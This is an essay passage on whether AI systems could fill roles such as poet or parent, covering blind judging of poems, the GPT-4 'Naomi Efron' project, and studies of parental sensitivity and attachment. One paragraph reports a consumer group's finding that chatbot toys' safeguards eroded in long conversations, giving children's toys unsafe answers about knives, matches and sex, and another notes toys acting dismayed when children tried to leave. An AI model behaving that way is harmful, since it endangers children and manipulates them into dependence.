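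Choosing what to publish is another part of a poet's work that a single poem hides. Suppose a poet writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are good. If she published a random selection, about 10 per cent of her book would be good. If she recognises 80 of the good drafts and wrongly keeps a tenth of the 900 bad ones, her book has 80 good poems and 90 bad ones, so it is

80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47 per cent good.

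Her ability to write a line is the same in both cases. If an editor made the selection, a blind judge would credit the poet with the editor's skill. Human poets also get such help. Ezra Pound cut Eliot's *The Waste Land* by about half, but Eliot chose to show it to him and decided which cuts to accept.

Poets also answer earlier poets. In another sonnet, Shakespeare says his mistress's eyes are nothing like the sun, which is much funnier to a reader who knows how many earlier sonnets had compared a lady's eyes to the sun. Davis found no literary or historical allusions in ChatGPT's fifty poems, but that fault was in an old model, and an examiner could easily check a new one for allusions. It would be much harder to test whether a poet can change what readers think a good poem is.

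### Poetry as a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called activities of this kind practices, meaning complex cooperative activities with standards of excellence that partly define them. He counted farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or laying bricks. Beginners have to accept standards they didn't set and may not yet see the point of. People who work within a practice for long enough also change its standards.

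MacIntyre thought that each practice has goods that people can get only by taking part in it or in something very similar, and that people without that experience can't judge those goods. His example was a child who learns chess because an adult gives him sweets to play. As long as he plays only for the sweets, he has no reason not to cheat. Once he enjoys chess for its own sake, he would defeat only himself by cheating. A model trained on the approval of casual readers would be somewhat like the child playing for sweets, and one would expect it to write easy, pleasant poems.

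Emily Dickinson shows how a poet can change the standards for judging poems. When her first editors published her in 1890, they made some of her loose rhymes exact and tidied her punctuation. Later readers came to admire the loose rhymes and original punctuation. Smithsonian magazine repeats Porter's remark to New Scientist that Dickinson sometimes broke the expected rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's imitations of her never did. Good judges in 1890, not knowing who wrote which poems, might well have preferred the imitations.

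A test's standard of success has to be set before the test starts, so a poem can't get credit for meeting a standard that readers will adopt because of that poem. This is the best support poetry gives the role argument. But Dickinson published only about ten of her nearly 1,800 poems in her lifetime and had no public position as a poet. She took part in poetry by reading it, writing it and sending poems to friends. Nobody could hold her to any duties as a poet, so she had no role. If her work shows great intelligence, a poet can have great intelligence without filling that role.

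Other people also spent decades winning readers over to her rhymes, mostly after her death, so that success can't be part of her ability. Her own contribution was seeing that a rhyme could be better for being slightly off. That seems to be intelligence, and it resembles the minister's discovery that waiting lists were the wrong problem.

A system can't break a rule on purpose until it can tell when the rule is being broken. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this ability on classical Chinese verse, which has strict rules of metre. Two professional scholars scored 150 poems that three AI models had written and other AI models had already judged. The scholars found serious metrical faults in one model's poems that the AI judges had failed to penalise. Those judges had not fully learned a standard found in textbooks. Newer models may have learned it, and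 anyone could check by repeating the test.

### Naomi Efron's first book

Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, tried to teach a machine the practice. Over seven months they held fourteen sessions of about two hours each with GPT-4, run like a poetry workshop:

1. They explained a principle, such as avoiding clichés or using biblical allusions.
2. GPT-4 wrote Hebrew poems that applied it.
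3. They criticised the poems, and GPT-4 revised them.
4. GPT-4 restated the principle in its own words for use in later sessions.

At their request, GPT-4 also invented a poet, Naomi Efron, with a short biography, a portrait and a manifesto. It wrote fifty poems, half of them after the workshop ended, and proposed an order for a book. The publisher E-vrit released the book in 2025, after a human editor removed a few poems and moved others.

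Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three of Efron's poems and three by established Israeli poets. They took Efron's for human work 52 per cent of the time and the poets' 54 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 had written 30 poems for this test, and Tohar and colleagues picked from them, partly to avoid near-duplicates. Anyone who read all 30 would have seen how Efron's poems repeat each other, which people who read only three could not.

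The poems have a consistent style. The word "between" appears unusually often, and the poems describe memories and silences as things that fit into drawers and bags. Tohar and colleagues also say that the collection shows Efron's abilities evolving, but their analysis counts words across the whole book, which can establish only a consistent style. To show development, they would have to compare the early poems with the late ones and find more than a change of subject.

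They also suggest that Efron's self-reference narrows the gap between people and machines. In one poem the speaker says "I" for the first time and it sounds like someone else. This is weak evidence, because a model asked to invent a poet would probably write such a poem anyway. GPT-4 could better meet a modest version of Jefferson's demand that a machine should know it had written its sonnet. It had access to material from earlier sessions, so an examiner could ask which version of a line came first and why it changed.

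The workshop has the same problem as the shops in which people kept rescuing the manager, because the teachers chose each principle and decided whether a revision had worked. A human student also depends on teachers at first, but eventually she disagrees with them about a poem and is sometimes right. Tohar and colleagues don't describe a case in which GPT-4 rejected their criticism and persuaded them. They don't report any reviews of the book either, so their evidence is about how people received single poems, not how other poets received Efron.

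### Judging whole collections blind

Supporters of test batteries can propose better tests than a guess about six poems. Trained readers could judge whole collections without authors' names, as the judges of many American first-book prizes already do. To test self-criticism, examiners could ask a model to choose the best ten of its own hundred drafts and compare its choices with those of several good editors. To test revision, they could have it take a poem through six drafts without anyone's comments, then show readers the first and sixth in random order and ask which is better. These tests would measure real parts of a poet's work, and a system could take them without anyone considering it a poet.

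Blind judging removes the author's name so that prejudice can't affect the verdict, and that prejudice is considerable. Porter and Machery decided what to tell each person about a poem's author, and being told it was a machine was enough to lower the ratings. In the Czech experiment, people's average liking was 2.3 for stanzas they believed to be human and 1.0 for those they believed to be a machine's, though Marklová and colleagues say that people may have guessed "machine" because they disliked a stanza.

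Removing the writer's name also hides what the writer had to learn from. Suppose Dickinson wrote a poem with off rhymes in 1862, and a model that has read all of Dickinson produces the same poem. A blind judge must give both the same mark, but Dickinson showed more intelligence, for the same reason that someone who discovers a proof shows more than someone who has read it. Examiners could tell the judges what each writer had read and who chose the poems, without saying which writer was a machine, but a reading list that included most of the internet would probably reveal the machine.

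Blind judging removes some things that have little to do with intelligence. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told trained writers that they had preferred a machine's work, many concluded that the point of writing lay more in process and intention than in the quality of the result. That would be moving the goalposts if they had been defending the claim that machines can't write well, but people may reasonably care who wrote something. A man would still want his dead grandmother's real letters even if a forged one were better written. But Lasky, the only living poet in Porter and Machery's experiment, said there was room for all poets, "even robot poets".

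The battery's hardest task is to measure development, and a longer version of the Efron project could attempt it. GPT-4 or a successor would write three books over several years, choosing the poems itself and deciding which criticism to accept. Trained readers would get the books without dates and try to put them in the order they were written. Three books can be ordered in six ways, so a reader who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. If readers did no better than that, the work would not have developed in any way they could see. If they did much better, they would still have to explain what had changed and whether it was an improvement, since a poet can get steadily worse.

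By then the model would have spent years making and defending a body of work, so this is close to the extension reply, with readers' judgments instead of a bank balance as the measure of success. That body of work would be far better evidence than another thousand single poems. Readers might still repeat the mistake of Dickinson's editors and mark down the most original book, as prize judges sometimes do with human poets.

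## Raising a child

Raising a child is the hardest to test of the roles that supporters of the role argument mention, because it takes about two decades and a parent can't start again with the same child. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while people in forager societies can't support themselves until they are at least fifteen. In Focus 580's *Maternal Thinking*, a 1989 radio interview, the philosopher Sara Ruddick said that her younger child was 23 and that she thought she was still learning.

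There are also very few attempts to judge a parent by. *Constructing Maternal Thinking*, a review of Ruddick's book, contrasts mothers with jockeys. A jockey does much the same thing in England as in Italy, whereas a mother typically does her work only a few times, in one place and one culture. The effect of lame horses on a jockey's record averages out over hundreds of races, but a mother of two has too few attempts for bad luck to average out.

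The aim of raising a child also changes as the child grows up. *Introduction: The Social Science of Caregiving* (2025) describes carers who promote a person's objective well-being, as when they feed an infant, carers who follow the person's own view of what is best for her, and carers who try to give her the means to pursue her own goals. It calls this last kind of care especially vivid in adolescence. Suppose a father hopes that his baby daughter will become a doctor, but at sixteen she wants to leave school and build boats. Her wish now has to count for something, and she will have a say in whether he was a good father, although she couldn't talk when he started raising her.

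An examiner could set a more general standard at the start, such as whether the child grows up able to choose her own aims and is glad of her upbringing. Some parents would reject this standard because they most want to pass on a faith or a family farm. How the daughter judges her upbringing at thirty also depends partly on how her parents raised her. A woman whose parents taught her never to question them may praise them more warmly than one who learned to argue.

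### Ruddick's three demands

In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), Ruddick argued that people who work at a practice come to think in ways that suit its aims. In *Rethinking Ruddick and the Ethnocentrism Critique of Maternal Thinking*, Keller (2010) sets out the three aims that Ruddick thought define mothering: protecting the child's life, fostering her emotional, cognitive, sexual and social growth, and training her to be someone whom both her mother can appreciate and other people can accept. As Radical Philosophy's *Sara Ruddick, 1935–2011* explains, men can do this work as well as women, and the child need not be biologically theirs.

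The three demands often conflict. Ruddick, in *Making Connections Between Parenting and Peace*, retells a story by the poet Audre Lorde, whose son Jonathan ran away when other children bullied him. Lorde had been urging him to fight back, which made him more ashamed of running. Ruddick uses the story to discuss violence, but all three demands are in it:

1. Protection: a boy who hits back may put an end to the bullying, or he may get a worse beating.
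2. Growth: Jonathan was learning to think of himself as a coward.
3. Acceptability: people expect boys to fight back, so running away could cost him their respect. But Lorde also had to be able to approve of the man he would become, and she saw that she was about to teach him that might makes right.

A friend suggested another approach. Lorde sat down on the hallway steps, took Jonathan on her lap and told him how frightened she had been of fights after school when she was his age. She wrote that his face showed relief and total disbelief.

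A good language model would probably suggest something similar if an examiner described the case. But the description would have to mention the boy's shame, which Lorde herself had for some time taken as a sign that he needed to stand up for himself. With her friend's help, she worked out that he could go on avoiding fights as long as he felt better about it. We can't tell from the story whether the bullies left him alone, or whether the same talk would have helped a different boy.

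Ruddick sets this story beside another. A seven-year-old girl's new bicycle disappeared from the lawn. Her father got into his van, found the boys who had taken it and another child's bicycle, and knocked them off the bikes. His wife told this with pride, and the writer David Blankenhorn repeated it to praise the way fathers protect their families. Ruddick thinks it suggests to children that force is the best or only recourse. Nobody disputes what the father did, but an examiner grading him would have to decide whether Blankenhorn or Ruddick is right about it.

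Critics have also disputed the three demands themselves. Keller describes the complaint that Ruddick generalised from her own life as a white, well-educated American. Ruddick largely kept her account despite this, but she accepted another criticism, that she had written as if no child were disabled. In 2002, thirteen years after her book came out, she adopted the philosopher Eva Kittay's proposal to add a further ideal, fostering the capacity to experience joy. A child with a severe disability may never live independently, however well her parents look after her, so judging them by her progress towards independence would underrate them. Ruddick's revision therefore changed what a test of mothering would have to cover.

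### Gopnik on care as a form of intelligence

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, calls care a "distinct form of intelligence" in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence* (2026). She thinks theorists have neglected it because they picture people as agents who pursue their own goals and bargain with others doing the same. Care, she says in an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025), is "sort of the opposite of that". According to Gopnik, a mother helps her son get what he needs to achieve his goals without simply adding them to her own, and she does so even though she recognises that his goals differ from hers and may conflict with them.

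Legg and Hutter, whose formula for intelligence adds up rewards, could try to include care by making the child's success the parent's reward. Suppose the reward is the share of the child's aims that she achieves. One girl grows up with ten ambitious aims and achieves four of them. Another girl's parents teach her to want only two easy things, and she gets both. The parents' scores are

4 ÷ 10 = 40 per cent and 2 ÷ 2 = 100 per cent,

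so the parents who stunted their daughter do better. Counting achievements instead would favour the first parents, but it would also reward parents who filled a child's head with hundreds of trivial aims. The difficulty is that parents help to shape the aims by which such a formula would judge them.

This is a good reason to doubt that any simple score captures good care, but it doesn't show that care takes a separate kind of intelligence. A carer has to read what a child feels, foresee what the child will need next year, and judge when help has become interference. Examiners could test each of these abilities to some extent. Gopnik is right that they have mostly neglected to do so, and even the broad battery by Hendrycks and colleagues gives little weight to understanding other people.

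To show that care is distinct, someone would have to find that people's skill at it is largely independent of their other abilities. That may be true, since plenty of people who did badly at school bring up children well. But Gopnik's biological evidence helps explain why people are willing to care for babies much more than how they know what to do. She describes hormones and brain mechanisms that lead mammalian mothers to put their babies' needs before their own, and similar changes in fathers and grandparents who actively look after babies.

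Gopnik has also suggested that AI researchers who want a machine's goals to match people's should study caregivers. Parents face a similar problem, since they are raising someone who will act on her own goals, but they don't usually consider it a failure if those goals differ from theirs.

### What a few visits can predict

Supporters of tests can answer that people already judge parents from samples of their behavior. The best-known method comes from Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who studied 26 families in Baltimore in the 1960s. Observers spent about four hours in each home every three weeks during the baby's first year, roughly 70 hours in all. They rated the mother's sensitivity on a nine-point scale, based on whether she noticed the baby's signals, understood them, and responded promptly and suitably. At about twelve months, researchers watched the baby for about 20 minutes in an unfamiliar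 playroom while the mother twice left and returned. A securely attached baby typically goes to her for comfort and then resumes playing. *The key to raising secure children* (Deneault and Madigan, 2024) links secure attachment to later learning, empathy and control of emotions.

Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and paternal sensitivity*, combined 174 sets of results covering 22,914 pairs of child and caregiver. Sensitivity and security had a correlation of 0.25, which means that differences in one account for

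0.25² ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent, of the differences in the other. If both follow a bell curve, a child whose parent is more sensitive than average has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(0.25) ÷ π ≈ 0.58

of being more secure than average, compared with 0.42 for other children. The link is real, since the margin of error runs only from 0.22 to 0.28, but nobody could use it to predict how one particular child will turn out.

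Poor measurement may hide a closer link. If half the variation in each measure were noise, the correlation without noise would be

0.25 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and sensitivity would account for 25 per cent of the differences in security. Longer visits would therefore help, though three-quarters of the differences would still have other causes.

The HOME inventory, developed by Bettye Caldwell and Robert Bradley, covers the home as well as the parent. A visitor spends about an hour in the home and answers 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the parent talks to the child unprompted and whether there are suitable toys. In early studies, HOME scores had correlations of about 0.5 or more with the child's IQ at three. But parents who provide many books also pass on their genes. In the Colorado Adoption Project, the correlation between HOME scores and children's mental development at two was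 about 0.4 in ordinary families and about 0.3 in adoptive ones, so inheritance probably explains part of the correlation.

Before approving anyone to adopt, agencies interview applicants over several months, visit their home, take up references and check their health and criminal records. Julie Selwyn and colleagues found in *Beyond the Adoption Order* (2014) that only 3.2 per cent of adoptions in England broke down within twelve years. This figure doesn't show how well the agencies judge applicants, because they would have been right just as often if they had picked the same families by drawing lots. To find out how much their judgement adds, someone would have to place children with the applicants they rejected, which no agency would do. Nearly two-thirds of the breakdowns came while the child was at secondary school, usually long after the assessment. Agencies also don't rely on the assessment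 alone. Social workers keep visiting after the child moves in, and a court makes the adoption final only later.

A correlation of 0.25 is weaker evidence against the sampling reply than it seems, because it partly reflects how little any parent controls. Temperament, friends, teachers and luck also affect a child. Even a perfect record of everything a father did might predict his daughter's happiness poorly, so the modest correlation doesn't show that the observers misjudged the parents. The sampling reply depends more on whether a few visits show what the same parent is like the rest of the time.

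There the trouble is when the visits happen. A girl who is awake for fourteen hours a day is awake for

14 × 365 × 18 ≈ 92,000

hours before she turns eighteen. Seventy hours would be a respectable sample of these if researchers could draw them at random. But Ainsworth's seventy hours all came from the first year, and nobody can observe a random hour from a childhood that hasn't happened yet. A mother who is wonderful with a baby may be hopeless with a fifteen-year-old who has stopped speaking to her. Madigan and colleagues found that fathers' sensitivity was more closely linked to attachment when the fathers and children were older, so even the same rating may not mean the same thing at every age.

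The timing of the test also matters. Gopnik reports that early care programmes often have "sleeper effects". Gains in school test scores may fade within a few years, while effects on health and on the chance of going to prison last much longer. Someone who measured the results at age ten could conclude that the care had achieved very little.

### Machines in parts of the role

Nobody has given a machine a child to raise, and doing so to settle an argument would be deeply wrong, so the extension reply can't be carried through in this case. But machines have taken on parts of the work.

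Part of raising a child is teaching it the sounds of a language. In an experiment that Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu published in 2003, Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American babies for twelve sessions of 25 minutes. The researchers then tested whether the babies, who had learned to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed, could tell two Mandarin sounds apart. The babies who had spent the sessions with Mandarin speakers scored about 66 per cent, about as well as babies in Taiwan, while those who had spent them with English speakers scored 57 per cent. Other babies saw the same Mandarin speakers on a screen or heard only their voices, and showed no measurable learning.

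This is good evidence that a recording is no substitute for a person, at least at nine months. But a recording can't respond when the baby looks away. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged between two and two and a half. The toddlers learned from an adult on a live video call about as well as from one in the room, but not from a recording of an adult talking to another child. They apparently learned because the adult responded to them. If the same is true of babies and speech sounds, a machine that responds well might teach babies too, and a modern language model is far more like the video call than the recording.

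Parents already use language models for advice. In a 2024 study, researchers at the University of Kansas showed 116 parents advice about children's medicine, sleep and diet, some from ChatGPT and some from experts. The parents saw little difference between the two, and where they did see one, they tended to trust ChatGPT more. Like the experiments with poems, the study measured how the text sounded to readers. To find out whether the advice was good, the researchers would have had to track how children did when their parents followed it.

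In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported on several toys with built-in chatbots. The toys mostly deflected unsuitable questions in brief exchanges, but their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices. The testers were adults trying to elicit unsuitable answers, and the models behind those toys are now old. Still, an hour is a normal length for a child's game, and a five-minute inspection would have passed a toy that was unsafe for children.

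Older children often choose to talk to machines. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion. About a third of the users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. This is some evidence that the machines converse well, but satisfaction is a poor measure of care, because good parents regularly have to disappoint their teenagers. PIRG also found toys that acted dismayed when the tester wanted to leave. Parents try to raise children who can manage without them, but a company may earn more if children stay dependent on its product.

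### Skill, standing and caring

If a machine took over most of the work of bringing up a boy, critics would say that it still wasn't his parent. They might mean that it lacked the skill, that it lacked the standing of being this boy's parent, or that it didn't care about him. People can have any of these without the others:

| | Skill | Standing | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother in her first week with a newborn | Very little | Yes | Yes |
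| A father who left years ago and never writes | Unknown | In law | No |
| An excellent nanny who works only for the wages | Yes | No | No |
| A great-aunt who has raised the boy without any papers | Yes | In his eyes only | Yes |

Skill at raising a child is clearly part of intelligence. It includes reading a boy's moods and noticing, when he is fourteen, that the rules that suited him at nine now only teach him to lie. Ordinary tests can measure much of this skill, but they are worst at measuring the parts that take years to show.

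A parent's social or legal standing is not part of her intelligence. *Mothering and Motherhood* observes that society often recognises only the woman registered as a child's mother as the mother, although others can feed, bathe and train the child. When a judge signs an adoption order, a woman who has fostered a girl for three years becomes her legal mother without becoming more intelligent. Other people confer the position, as they do with ministers. Ruddick used the word "parent" much more broadly than the law does, including teachers, nannies and neighbours who took serious responsibility for a child and made caring for her a significant part of their lives.

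But a skilled person's standing with a child affects what they can achieve. When Lorde told Jonathan that she used to be afraid, it helped because he had been ashamed in front of her. A stranger could have said the same words to little effect. A brilliant new stepfather would have the same problem, and so would a machine without her place in the boy's life, even if it understood his shame perfectly. An examiner who saw only the machine's failure would wrongly mark down its intelligence.

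Caring is the difficult one. At first a baby may not need to know that anyone cares about her. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) point out that an infant could learn to predict that crying brings a face, and could cry to bring it, without any idea that her mother comes because she cares. But Gopnik describes studies suggesting that children of four and five already take it as a sign of care when someone helps without expecting anything in return, as a mother does when she puts a blanket on her child. From about that age, a child can wonder why the machine is being kind to her.

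One could argue that caring is part of intelligence because it determines what people notice. Gopnik knows a home-care nurse who set rat traps in her patients' rooms because it seemed the obvious thing to do, although health insurance didn't pay for it. An indifferent colleague might have visited the same rooms for a year without thinking about rats. Over twenty years with a child, such small differences in attention would add up to a large difference in what a carer knows.

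In that case, though, the indifferent colleague lacks the habit of noticing dangers that aren't on his list, and examiners can look for that habit without asking about his feelings. Another colleague who felt nothing for the patients but was thorough enough to notice the droppings and set the traps would be no less intelligent than the nurse. It is unclear whether anyone could be that thorough with a child for two decades without coming to love her. Gopnik thinks that people come to love others by looking after them. Nobody knows whether anything similar would happen in a machine.

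A parent's caring also matters to the child for its own sake. Suppose a woman of twenty discovers that her father never felt anything for her, though he had read every good book on raising children, watched her closely, changed his mind when he was wrong, and let her go off to build boats. She would have good reason to be devastated, but not to think he lacked intelligence.
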